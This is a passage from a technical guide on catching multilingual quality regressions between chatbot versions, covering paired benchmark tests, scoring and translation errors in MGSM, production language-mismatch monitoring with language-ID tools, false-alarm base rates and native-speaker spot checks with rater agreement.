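The team can reduce noise by running each prompt several times on both versions. For each prompt, it subtracts the old version's share of correct answers from the new version's, then tests whether the average difference is below zero. The 400 prompts still count as 400 observations, however many times the team runs them.

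Repeating the same prompts has diminishing returns. If chance causes half the variation in the Polish example, the smallest drop the test can reliably detect is 4.6 points with one run per prompt, 3.6 with five runs and 3.3 with a hundred, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Running 2,000 different prompts once each, which takes as many responses as the five runs, would lower it to 2.1. New prompts therefore improve detection more than reruns do, but a native speaker has to write them, while a rerun needs only computer time.

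How a team combines repeated runs can change how large a problem appears. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of agents, ran each of 160 scenarios three times in every language. The figures below are for Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that test execution.

| Measure | English | Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs that succeeded | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 points |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 88.1% | 84.4% | 3.7 points |
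| Scenarios with three successes | 69.4% | 54.4% | 15.0 points |

The second row shows whether the model can do a task in Spanish at all. Most users care more about the third row, since they expect a chatbot to work every time. For a release test, the team should choose one measure before it sees any results.

Repeated runs can also make a result look too certain. The benchmark gives a 95% interval of 66% to 74% for the Spanish success rate, which is what 480 independent runs would produce. But if the model fails a scenario once, it is more likely to fail it again. The three Spanish figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, so a more realistic interval is roughly 65% to 76%.

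### When the test is wrong

A bad test can make a model look worse in some languages than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. At first, every model tested seemed to have trouble outside English. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but 80.0% in French.

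Part of this gap came from the script that extracted the final number from each answer. The researchers first used a widely used script from the data-science site Kaggle, which follows English conventions by deleting commas and treating a full stop as a decimal point. It turns a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, into 2, and "18,00" into 1800. With a better script, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%.

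Most of the remaining gap came from errors in the questions. A German translation turned "every second glass" into "each additional glass", which changes the price. Another dropped the word "not", so it asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not. With the corrected questions and the better script, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English. The gap had shrunk from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

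Some gaps between languages were real. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS 20B, still solved 81.2% of the corrected problems in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

Translation errors mostly cancel out in a regression test, because both versions get the same questions. Extraction errors may not, even with the same script, because a new version can change how it writes numbers. The paper's Bengali results for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model show how serious this problem can be.

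| Bengali test | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions and script | 74.0% | 45.2% |
| Original questions, better script | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Corrected questions, better script | 85.6% | 91.2% |

The larger model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the original script marked as wrong. A developer who replaced the 12B model with the 27B one would have seen the Bengali score fall by almost 29 points and might have cancelled the update, even though it was an improvement. A Bengali reader would have spotted the scoring error after reading a few answers.

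Translation errors can also favour the weaker version. In one German problem, "Tuesday" was mistranslated as "Thursday", but most models still gave the intended answer. A new version that follows the text more literally could lose points on such a problem without being worse.

Peter and colleagues found many of the errors by looking for questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate these questions and checked whether models could then solve them. This method needs models that are already good at the task, and it misses errors that don't stop models from guessing the right answer. In a regression test, a native speaker can start with the answers that changed, of which there are only 44 in the Polish example.

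### Questions that are too easy or too familiar

Today's best models answer most of the questions on these benchmarks correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 93.2%, with the next two models within a point. On MMMLU, the benchmark site LLM Stats ranks Claude Mythos Preview first at 92.7%.

Researchers call tests like MGSM saturated because they can hardly separate the leading models any more. Many of the remaining errors may also come from mistakes in the test problems. In German, GPT-5 scored 93.6% on the original problems and 99.6% on the corrected ones.

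A saturated test can still be useful for detecting regressions. If the old version reliably answers 93% of the Bengali questions correctly and the new one only 85%, something is wrong, and the drop is easier to see than it would be at 50%, where scores vary more by chance. But the test can't detect damage to anything harder than its questions. For example, a new version might write much clumsier Bengali and still choose the right option every time.

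Models may also have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared how seven recent models performed on the original questions and on paraphrases. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably memorised some of it. The test flagged 45.5% of model-language pairs for MGSM. For MMMLU, Global-MMLU and INCLUDE, it flagged 2% or less, which is no more than chance would produce.

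That is reassuring but not conclusive. Uppadhyay and colleagues also cite evidence that a model which has memorised an English test scores better on translations of it. They warn that their own method works less well in languages with little data, so an apparently clean result in Yoruba may only mean that the paraphrases were poor.

Contamination distorts a comparison between versions most when only the new version has seen the questions, for example because the benchmark appeared online between the two training runs. Memorised answers can then hide a real loss of ability in a language. A developer can avoid this by keeping some prompts private and replacing them from time to time.

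### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's test results. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. None of the eight closed models in this group disclosed the mix of languages in its training data.

The multilingual results that get the most attention are averages, which could hide a regression in any one language. In a Hacker News discussion of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a reader's table lists the model at 92.7% on MMMLU, compared with 91.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.6% to 93.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table has no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A similar Hacker News list for Claude Mythos 5 shows 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 92.9% on MILU (a benchmark of Indian languages) and 90.5% on INCLUDE. Both lists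 are second-hand.

Anthropic and Artificial Analysis both publish results by language. On its *multilingual support* page, Anthropic warns that performance varies between languages and takes its metrics from professional translations of MMLU into 14 languages. Artificial Analysis breaks its Global-MMLU-Lite scores down into 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Outsiders can use such scores to compare a model with its predecessor in each language if both were tested on the same questions under the same conditions. They can't run McNemar's test on the scores, because it requires the individual answers.

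Test conditions do change. According to the change log of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September 2026 because it had misconfigured the test. The error would have distorted any comparison between the first scores and an older model's. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, it added results for Astra on the new versions. Multilingual tests also need to be rerun when they change, because a corrected translation or a better script can change a score more than a model update does.

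A system card would make regressions visible if it also reported, for each language, how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

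## Monitoring the language of production replies

Tests run before release can't find a fault that starts afterward. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, for example, came from a change to its servers, not from a new model. To catch faults like this, a company can keep checking production replies, the ones it sends to real users.

The basic check compares the language of each reply with the language of the user's message. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need ratings. If users rate 1% of replies, an A/B test based on thumbs down ignores the other 99%, while a language check can use every reply, including those to people who leave without complaining. It can also detect severe faults quickly. If the share of Finnish messages that get an English reply jumps from 1% to 10%, roughly 100 replies are enough to detect the change, or about half an hour of traffic in a language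 with 5,000 replies a day.

Datadog's *Language Mismatch* describes a commercial monitor that covers 61 languages. The monitor flags replies that aren't in the user's language, except when the exchange is mainly code or other structured data.

### Building the monitor

A company can build its own monitor in four steps.

1. Remove the parts of each message and reply that have no language of their own, such as code, links and numbers. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), who compared eight labelling tools in *CommonLID*, found that the tools coped better with messy text after they had removed digits and punctuation and changed capitals to lower case.
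2. Label the language of the message. If it is too short, use the language of the user's earlier messages, or else "unknown".
3. Label each sentence of the reply and take the most common label, so that one quoted English sentence doesn't turn a Finnish reply into an English one.
4. For each version of the chatbot, count the replies for every pair of message language and reply language.

The company can keep these counts and delete the text, which helps where privacy rules limit what engineers can read, as they do at Anthropic. The table below uses invented numbers for the week before an update and the week after it.

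| Language of message | Week | Replies | In English | In Finnish | In Spanish | In others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Before | 400,000 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| English | After | 400,000 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Finnish | Before | 50,000 | 2.6% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Finnish | After | 50,000 | 3.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | Before | 100,000 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.5% |
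| Spanish | After | 100,000 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 0.5% |

The share of Finnish messages answered in English has risen from 2.6% to 3.4%. That is 400 more English replies in a week, far too many to be due to chance. The table also shows which language replaced Finnish, which may help engineers find the cause. A shift to English could come from training on too much English, while replies in ten unrelated languages would look more like a server fault.

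An alarm on every cell would go off constantly, since a table for 50 languages has 2,500 cells. The team can watch one number per row instead, the share of replies that aren't in the language of the message. The alarm should also require a minimum change, because with enough replies even a trivial change is statistically significant. The team can base this minimum on how much the share varies in weeks without an update. If the Finnish share has moved between 2.8% and 3.2% in such weeks, an alarm at 3.5% wouldn't go off for the usual variation but would catch the rise from 3.0% to 3.8% in the table.

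As in an A/B test, the team should treat users, not replies, as the independent observations, because a chatbot that keeps replying in English can produce 20 mismatches in one conversation.

### How language identification works

Most large text-processing projects label languages with tools based on fastText. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of one such tool and explains the method. The tool splits a text into words and short sequences of letters, looks up a list of numbers it has learned for each of them, and adds the lists together. It uses the sum to calculate a score for every language, then labels the text with the highest-scoring one. A Finnish text scores high for Finnish because it contains many common Finnish words and endings.

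Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Finnish, precision is the share of texts labelled Finnish that are Finnish, and recall is the share of Finnish texts that are labelled Finnish. The scores below come from Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, who averaged them across languages.

| Tool | Clean translated text | Social media | Web pages | All test sets, 76 shared languages |
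|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 91.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| CLD2 (Google) | 87.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| CLD3 (Google) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |

Only the last column compares the tools on the same languages. In the other columns, each tool's average covers only the languages it supports, which helps CLD2 on web pages because it supports fewer rare languages. The newer OpenLID-v3 performs about as well as OpenLID-v2 and GlotLID on general tests.

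A chatbot's replies are mostly long and correctly spelled, so they resemble the clean text more than the web pages. Users' messages are shorter and messier, so many of a monitor's errors will probably come from mislabeling the language of the message.

GlotLID's average false positive rate on the 76 languages is 0.1%, which means that for each language, it wrongly gives that label to about 0.1% of the texts in other languages. Over 76 languages, that adds up to roughly 8% of all texts mislabeled, not one in 1,000. A monitor's false alarms depend on how often correct Finnish replies get some other label, and a team should measure this on its own replies.

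A large language model doesn't label languages better than GlotLID. In a smaller test by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 91.8 on the 76 languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

### Where labels go wrong

Very short texts often can't be labelled by language, because a text like "Taxi?" could belong to dozens of them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than 10 characters from their test because labelling them was not a meaningful task.

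Names and dates cause errors even in longer texts. Fedorova and colleagues found errors on the name "Georg Johannes Toft", which is valid in any language that uses the Latin alphabet, and on the delivery date "Levering 15. juli 2018".

A tool that can only choose among languages mislabels code, because it has to label it as one of them. OpenLID-v2 put a lot of code and similar text under a few labels, which Fedorova and colleagues call "trash bins", including Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. OpenLID-v3 has a separate label for text that isn't in a human language.

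The largest errors occur between close relatives such as Croatian and Serbian. On sentences from parliamentary debates, GlotLID recognised 90% of the Croatian but only 32% of the Serbian in Latin letters, while OpenLID-v3 recognised 79% of the Croatian and 54% of the Serbian. A reader can often tell the two apart by spelling, since milk is "mlijeko" in Croatian and "mleko" in Serbian, but the tools can give more weight to vocabulary that neighbouring languages share. In about a fifth of the mislabelled texts that Fedorova and colleagues examined, nothing distinguished the languages, so even a native speaker would have had trouble.

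A monitor that used GlotLID and gave Serbian its own row in the table could therefore count most correct Serbian replies as mismatches. The simplest solution is to combine Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian into one row. But the monitor then can't detect Serbian replies to Croatian users, who would notice them. A separate count of distinctively Serbian words such as "mleko" could catch some of these replies.

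Requiring two tools to agree reduces errors for most languages, and combining GlotLID and OpenLID-v3 gave the fewest false positives on general tests. But the two tools never agreed on tweets by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users.

### Conversations in more than one language

Text that mixes languages is hard to label, even for tools designed for it. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) tested three approaches and concluded that none was adequate.

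Chatbots also have trouble with messages that mix languages. Oh, Yoo and Oh (2025) gave leading models English-Korean prompts in *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, and even the best often failed to reply in the expected language. Their follow-up, *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for five models. Some of its prompts are sentences in one language with a few nouns from the other, such as an English question about doing a "워밍업 세트" (warm-up set). Native speakers expected replies to these in the language that supplied the grammar.

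When a mixed sentence had Korean grammar, the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. When it had English grammar, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 24% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 22%. All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so they were able to write in that language but had chosen the wrong one. GPT-4o wrote the mixed sentences, so these rates don't measure how often real users run into the problem.

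Real users rarely say which language they want a reply in. Oh and colleagues found that users did so in only 45 (13%) of 335 Korean-English conversations from a public collection of chats, often to request a translation. A monitor therefore can't determine which language the user wants from most mixed-language messages. It can still report these messages in a separate row and track changes in the reply language, which model updates can affect. In two families of open models, the versions trained on preferences replied in Korean more often than the untuned versions, including when users would expect English.

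A user may also write a message entirely in a different language from the conversation before it. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested this in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* with 182 conversations in each of four languages, all ending with a message in English. GPT-5 replied in English 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 8% of the time and otherwise stayed in the language of the conversation.

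Kim and colleagues treat these as different design choices, and nobody has established which one users prefer. But if a developer switched from one policy to the other, the monitor would show a very large change. To distinguish such a change from a fault, the table needs separate rows for messages that continue in the same language and messages that switch. Conversation length matters too, since Gemini 3 Pro followed the switch to English 82% of the time in short conversations and 61% in long ones.

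Replies can be mixed as well, and a simple pass rate treats one stray word the same as fifty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a finer measure, Language Confusion Entropy, in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*. If *p* is the share of the lines or words in a given language, then

*H* = −Σ(expected languages) (1 − *p*) log *p* − Σ(unexpected languages) *p* log *p*.

A reply entirely in Finnish, when only Finnish is expected, scores 0. With 2% of the words in English, it scores 0.079 (using natural logarithms). If the same 2% is spread evenly over four languages, the score rises to 0.106. A reply that is 80% English scores 1.47.

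If a reply that should be in Finnish is entirely in English, the share of Finnish is zero and the formula gives an infinite score. If the program skips languages that don't occur, the score is instead 0, the same as for a perfect reply. A team that uses the measure should therefore count completely wrong replies separately. In tests of 2024 models, the line-level version ranked results largely as the pass rate did (a correlation of −0.83), so simple percentages are probably enough for most alarms.

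### Why most flagged replies are fine

*Language Confusion Gate* describes language confusion as infrequent, and that creates a problem for any monitor. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is in the wrong language, and the monitor flags 95% of these replies but also 1% of the correct ones. In 100,000 replies, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 95 | 5 | 100 |
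| Right language | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged replies, about 9%, are actually in the wrong language. This share falls as the target gets rarer. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the extreme example of searching 100 billion web pages for 10,000 pages in a rare language. A tool that finds 99% of them and mislabels 0.01% of the other pages would collect 10 million wrong pages, and about 0.1% of its collection would be in the right language.

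Adding a second labelling tool and flagging a reply only when both tools agree might reduce false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, while lowering detection from 95% to 90%. About 47% of the flags would then be correct. The gain may be smaller because the tools can make the same mistakes. For example, OpenLID-v3 uses some of GlotLID's training data.

A team can compare two versions even if most flags are wrong, because the false alarms largely cancel out if the labelling tool makes errors at the same rate on both. For example, when true mismatches rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the flagged rate rises from about 1.1% to 1.3%. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, about 46,000 replies per version are enough to detect that increase. With a perfect labelling tool, the test would need only about 7,800 per version, so the false alarms make it roughly six times as large.

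The error rate may change with the update, though. If the new version writes shorter replies or includes more names, false alarms could rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, which would increase the share of flagged replies about as much as a tripling of true mismatches. To tell the two apart, someone who knows the language can read 200 flagged replies from each version. With the old version, about 17 of the 200 should be true mismatches. With the new version, there should be about 44 if true mismatches have tripled, and about 15 if only false alarms have increased.

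The team should also avoid changing its labelling tool during an update. OpenLID-v2 had no label for Serbian in Latin letters and usually labelled such texts Bosnian or Croatian. Switching to OpenLID-v3 would have changed those rows of the table even if the chatbot had stayed the same.

### When the traffic changes

Some mismatches, such as translations and English lessons, are what the user asked for. If such requests become more common, the monitor can falsely indicate a regression. Suppose the chatbot answers 60% of Finnish requests for translation or language practice in English, and 1% of all other Finnish messages. If these requests make up 2.7% of Finnish messages before the update and 4.1% after it, perhaps because the school year has started, the share of English replies rises from 2.6% to 3.4%, even though the model answers each kind of message as it did before. This is the same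 rise as in the invented table above.

The team can put messages that name another language, or contain words such as "translate", in a separate row. It should sort them by the message alone, because the update may have changed the reply. Separating them removes many legitimate mismatches but not all, since a student who pastes in an English exercise may not name any language.

A staged rollout deals with the problem better. The company gives the new version to a random 5% of users, then to more, so changes in traffic affect both versions alike, as in an A/B test. This works only if the company chooses the users at random. If it releases the new version in Finland before Sweden, almost all Finnish speakers change versions at the same time, and the team can only compare replies from before and after the release.

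A staged rollout is slower than a before-and-after comparison. In a language with 5,000 replies a day, a before-and-after comparison reaches 46,000 replies per version about nine days after the update, because the company already has the earlier replies. A rollout to half the users takes almost three weeks. A rollout to 5% of users requires only about 26,000 replies from the new version, since the old version's group is so large, but collecting them at 250 a day takes three and a half months.

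A sensible company would use the staged rollout to decide whether to release a version, at least in the languages with the most users. After the full release, it has to rely mostly on comparisons over time. Server faults are a partial exception. If a change has reached only some servers, the team can compare their replies with those from the other servers in the same hour, as long as users are routed to servers roughly at random.

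### Unexpected scripts and stock phrases

A check that takes less computation looks only at the characters. Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, records which script most characters belong to, such as Thai, Cyrillic or Latin. A program can therefore count replies containing a script that is unusual for the language and hasn't appeared earlier in the conversation. This check can find a single Thai word in a 300-word English answer, whereas language identification would label the whole answer as English.

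Each language needs its own list of normal scripts. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and maths in any language may contain Greek letters. Oh and colleagues ignored Chinese characters when they looked for foreign text in Korean replies, because Korean can use them. Stray characters from other languages, such as Japanese or Russian, still averaged 2.5% across the five models when the prompt's grammar was Korean.

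The script check produces few false alarms, so it can detect very small changes. If unexpected scripts normally appear in 1 of 10,000 Finnish replies, about 29,000 replies per version are enough to detect a rise to 5 in 10,000. With language labels, detecting a rise five times as large took 46,000 replies. However, the script check misses foreign words written in the same alphabet, as does the similar check in the Language Confusion Benchmark.

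To find stock phrases, a program can count every sequence of three to six words in each language, or of characters in Chinese and Thai, and list those whose share of replies has risen most. If an update had made ChatGPT's "我会稳稳地接住你" much more common, parts of the phrase would have been near the top of the Chinese list. In Finnish or Turkish, the program should also group forms of the same word, because the words in a phrase can take many endings.

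A frequent phrase isn't necessarily a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews such habits in English and Chinese and proposes separate measures of how often a phrase recurs and whether it suits its context. It also calls for language-specific annotation and exact records of the service.

The team should compare phrase rates with those of a much older version as well as the previous one, because a habit can grow over several versions, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did. A phrase that becomes 30% more common with each of five updates might never trigger an alarm, even though it would end up almost four times as common.

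### Poor writing in the right language

Language labels don't show whether a reply is well written. Fedorova and colleagues found three web pages that people had marked as not being Norwegian Bokmål but that were really Bokmål with many grammatical mistakes, including wrong genders and missing verbs, as if foreigners had written them. OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both labelled all three as Bokmål.

Oh and colleagues noticed that models correctly replying in Korean often used awkward transliterations or overly literal translations instead of natural expressions. These replies have the right label and script, and the phrase count misses them unless the same wording recurs. An update could therefore make Korean replies much clumsier without changing any number in the monitor.

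## Spot checks by native speakers

In a spot check, a few native speakers read a small sample of replies and report any problems. A Korean speaker who reads twenty replies from a new version may well notice stiff writing that the production monitor misses.

The best argument for spot checks is that native speakers can notice problems the company has never thought of. Test suites need a grading rule and monitors need something to count, so both require someone to define the fault in advance.

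*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) gives an example from Zendesk, a customer-service software company, where three native speakers read 100 customer-support dialogues that language models had written in Estonian. On average, they accepted 84% of the dialogues as coherent but gave them only 2.1 out of 3 for fluency. The lower score reflects their comments that the dialogues were too formal, contained expressions that felt translated from English, and sounded like a "B2 level speaker, not a native" (B2 is an upper-intermediate level for language learners). These comments are much more useful to an engineer than the score alone.

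Many such faults come from following English sentence patterns in another language. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a Swedish instruction for taking a selfie that uses "tittandes", a form that copies the English "looking", where idiomatic Swedish has "när du tittar mot kameran" ("when you look at the camera"). Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, quote a Chinese essay by Llama 3.1 that ends with "胜利者被宣布出来" ("the winner was announced"). The phrase is grammatical, but Chinese uses the passive much less than English, and native writers rarely put it this way.

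### A sound protocol

An employee who chats with the new model for an hour can find faults, but can't tell whether the old model had them too. A more careful check has six steps.

1. Collect about 100 messages that people really wrote in the language, including short ones, informal ones and a few long conversations.
2. Have both versions answer them, with the same settings as the product.
3. Show the two answers side by side in random order, without revealing which version wrote which. Raters who expect an improvement may otherwise find one.
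4. Ask raters to score each answer separately for correctness and naturalness, and then to say which they prefer, with ties allowed.
5. Ask them to mark any words that bother them and explain why in their own words.
6. Use at least two raters who work independently, and report how well they agree.

It also helps to include ten or so pairs in which the old version wrote both answers. If raters often find one answer in these pairs much worse than the other, they will probably find differences between the versions even if the update changed nothing.

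The largest recent study of this kind, *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), follows most of these steps. It collected ratings at Meta for 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. At least three people rated each pair, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared different models, not two versions of one chatbot. Native speakers translated the prompts from English templates and adapted them to their country, for example by filling in a local holiday. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers express themselves.

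Separate scores matter because an update can improve one quality and damage another. If the new Polish answers are more complete but stiffer, raters may prefer them overall, and their preference alone would not reveal the loss of naturalness. Whitehouse and colleagues use four scores, for fluency, tone, local tone and local facts. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers rated computer-generated speech 4.1 out of 5 for how much they understood but only 3.0 for naturalness. That study rated speech rather than text, but a single score would have hidden the same kind of difference.

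### What a small check can find

If an error affects a share *p* of replies, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* randomly chosen replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Replies with the error | Chance in 50 replies | Chance in 100 replies | Chance in 300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

A hundred replies are therefore enough to find most errors that a regular user would meet every week, but not a rare server fault.

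An error that doesn't appear in 100 replies may still exist. The 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 replies would have only a 5% chance of not containing the error. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of replies is a good approximation of the bound.

These figures hold only if the reader notices every error. A reader who overlooks half of them has only a 63% chance of catching an error that occurs in 2% of replies, and finding no errors then rules out only rates above about 6%. The sample also has to resemble real use, since 100 answers about cooking reveal little about how well the chatbot writes formal letters.

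### Whether the error has become more common

Finding an error in the new version doesn't show that the update caused it. Suppose a Czech reader finds two replies with the wrong grammatical gender among 100 from the new version. If the old version made no such mistake on the same prompts, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5, so the result is no evidence of a change.

Showing that an error has doubled from 1% to 2% of replies requires about 2,300 prompts, each answered by both versions. With 100 prompts, the check can reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate is about 12% or more. With 100 comparisons of overall preference and no ties, the test will usually detect a drop in the win rate only if it falls from 50% to about 36% or lower.

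A spot check is far better at finding faults than at measuring them. But once a reader has described a fault, the team can often measure it another way. For example, a program can search thousands of replies from both versions for a particular phrase, or a linguist can write 200 new prompts likely to trigger a particular mistake.

### Reading many replies together

The side-by-side comparison will miss phrases that are a problem only because the chatbot repeats them across responses, such as ChatGPT's promise in Chinese to "catch you steadily". Guo and colleagues tried to collect human ratings of naturalness, but their annotators found it hard to judge from individual texts.

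*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) counted phrases in large collections of text written by language models. "Testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in the English collection but only 7 times per million in a comparable collection of human writing. Someone who reads 100 replies of 200 words each would see the phrase four or five times at the models' rate and probably not at all at the human rate. In Czech, one Gemini model used "a to je" ("and that is") 1,921 times per million words, or about 38 times in 100 such replies. A native speaker checking a single answer would not mark such ordinary words.

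After scoring the pairs, each rater therefore needs to read all the answers from one version in a single sitting, still without knowing which version it is, and list the phrases, openings and endings that have become annoying. The rater then does the same for the other version, and the team counts the listed phrases in a much larger sample from both.

Someone still has to read the phrases in context. When OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Wu and colleagues recommend that annotators also record legitimate uses and that researchers sample both short and long conversations. Long conversations matter because a user may see the same phrase five times in an evening.

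Readers can miss even common patterns if no single instance looks odd. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a program trained to recognise translated text flagged 60.2% of the texts that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written directly in German. A native speaker who read sentences from the same model flagged none. The program relied partly on how often the common word "auch" ("also") appeared, since it is rarer in translations than in original German. Readers mostly objected to unusual words and combinations.

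That comparison is unfair to the reader, because the program judged passages of about 2,000 tokens while the reader saw only a few isolated sentences. The study had 60 German sentences across all its sources, and the reported percentages suggest seven or eight per model. A reader who would flag 30% of Gemini's sentences overall would still flag none in a sample of eight about 6% of the time.

An update can make such patterns worse in one language. Guo and colleagues measured how far models' vocabulary and sentence structure differ from those of human writers, with lower scores meaning more natural text. Their table shows some newer models scoring worse, although they report that newer models are consistently more natural. From Mistral v0.3 to the larger Mistral Nemo, the vocabulary score improved from 39.0 to 34.8 in Chinese but worsened from 28.7 to 31.3 in French. French sentence structure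 also became less natural. They did not test whether French readers could notice the difference.

### How well raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa or alpha, which correct for agreement by chance. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

How well native speakers agree with each other depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), they labelled phrases in which a model accepts or disputes a user's claim, a narrow task with fairly clear answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025), they made a looser judgement about whether answers showed common sense.

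| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Phrases that accept or dispute a claim | 2 in each of 5 languages | 200 lines per language | Kappa of at least 0.80 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Fluency, tone, local tone, local facts | At least 3 per pair | About 137 pairs per variety | Alpha of 0.84 |
| Chung and Freienthal | Coherence and fluency in Estonian | 3 | 100 dialogues | Kappa of 0.39 and 0.32 |
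| *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* | Common sense | 3 | 20 items | Two of three agreed on 75% to 95% of items |

The Estonian kappa of 0.39 makes agreement between the raters look worse than it was. If each rater accepts 84% of the dialogues, two raters will agree on 73% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.39 then means that they agreed on about 84%. When nearly all the answers are acceptable, a few disagreements are enough to produce a low kappa, so a team should also report the percentage of dialogues on which the raters agreed.

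The high figures need some caution too. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the raters corrected an existing set of labels, which probably made them agree more often than if they had labeled the items from scratch. The last row counts an item as agreed when any two of three raters chose the same label. With three equally likely labels, that would happen by chance 78% of the time.

Meta's agreement figure is the most impressive, and it isn't lower for languages with less training data. For fluency, alpha was 0.84 in Swahili and 0.76 in German, while Whitehouse and colleagues list 0.54 for Pariksha, a 2024 study in ten languages. But they also report that only 80% of Meta's paired ratings were within one point of each other. If alpha treats the five points on the rating scale as evenly spaced, that much disagreement should keep it below 0.8, so 0.84 may be too high.

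Meta got raters to agree more often by improving the procedure. In a pilot, its researchers struggled to agree on local tone in five languages they spoke themselves. They then rewrote the guidelines with concrete criteria, improved the prompts, screened raters with a test and trained one or two experts per language. The share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84%, although in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%.

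Raters can disagree even when they are careful. If one Estonian rater accepts a formal answer and another finds it cold, real users may be just as divided. The team should read both comments before averaging the scores.

### Dialect and region

A native speaker may still be the wrong person to check answers for many users of the language. A phone is "telemóvel" in Portugal and "celular" in Brazil. If an update shifts Portuguese answers towards Brazilian usage, Brazilians may welcome the change while readers in Portugal feel that the answers are no longer written for them. Suppose 80% of the raters are Brazilian and prefer the new version 55% of the time, while the other 20% are from Portugal and prefer it 30% of the time. The overall win rate is 50%, which hides the regression in Portugal.

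Whitehouse and colleagues recruited raters from the region where people speak each variety. They separate Brazilian from European Portuguese and Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Spain, and they include Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters. Their 47 varieties still leave large gaps. Argentine Spanish and Canadian French are missing, the only Swahili is Kenyan, and the only Arabic besides Egyptian is the formal standard language, which people rarely use in casual messages.

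A company can't run a separate check for every dialect, but it can record where each rater grew up and lives now, match raters to the regions with the most users, and compare their scores before combining them. Published tests rarely provide this information. In Uppadhyay and colleagues' audit, only 8 of 51 multilingual benchmarks reported their annotators' origin or education.

### Linguists, ordinary users and staff

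Professional linguists are a better choice than crowdsourced raters for finding subtle errors. *Remedy* (2025), a paper on scoring translations automatically, explains that professional translators mark and classify each error, while crowdsourced raters usually give an overall score, which may miss nuances when the translations are already good. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), expert translators found significant amounts of overly literal phrasing from every language model tested, in both English–Chinese and German–English translation.

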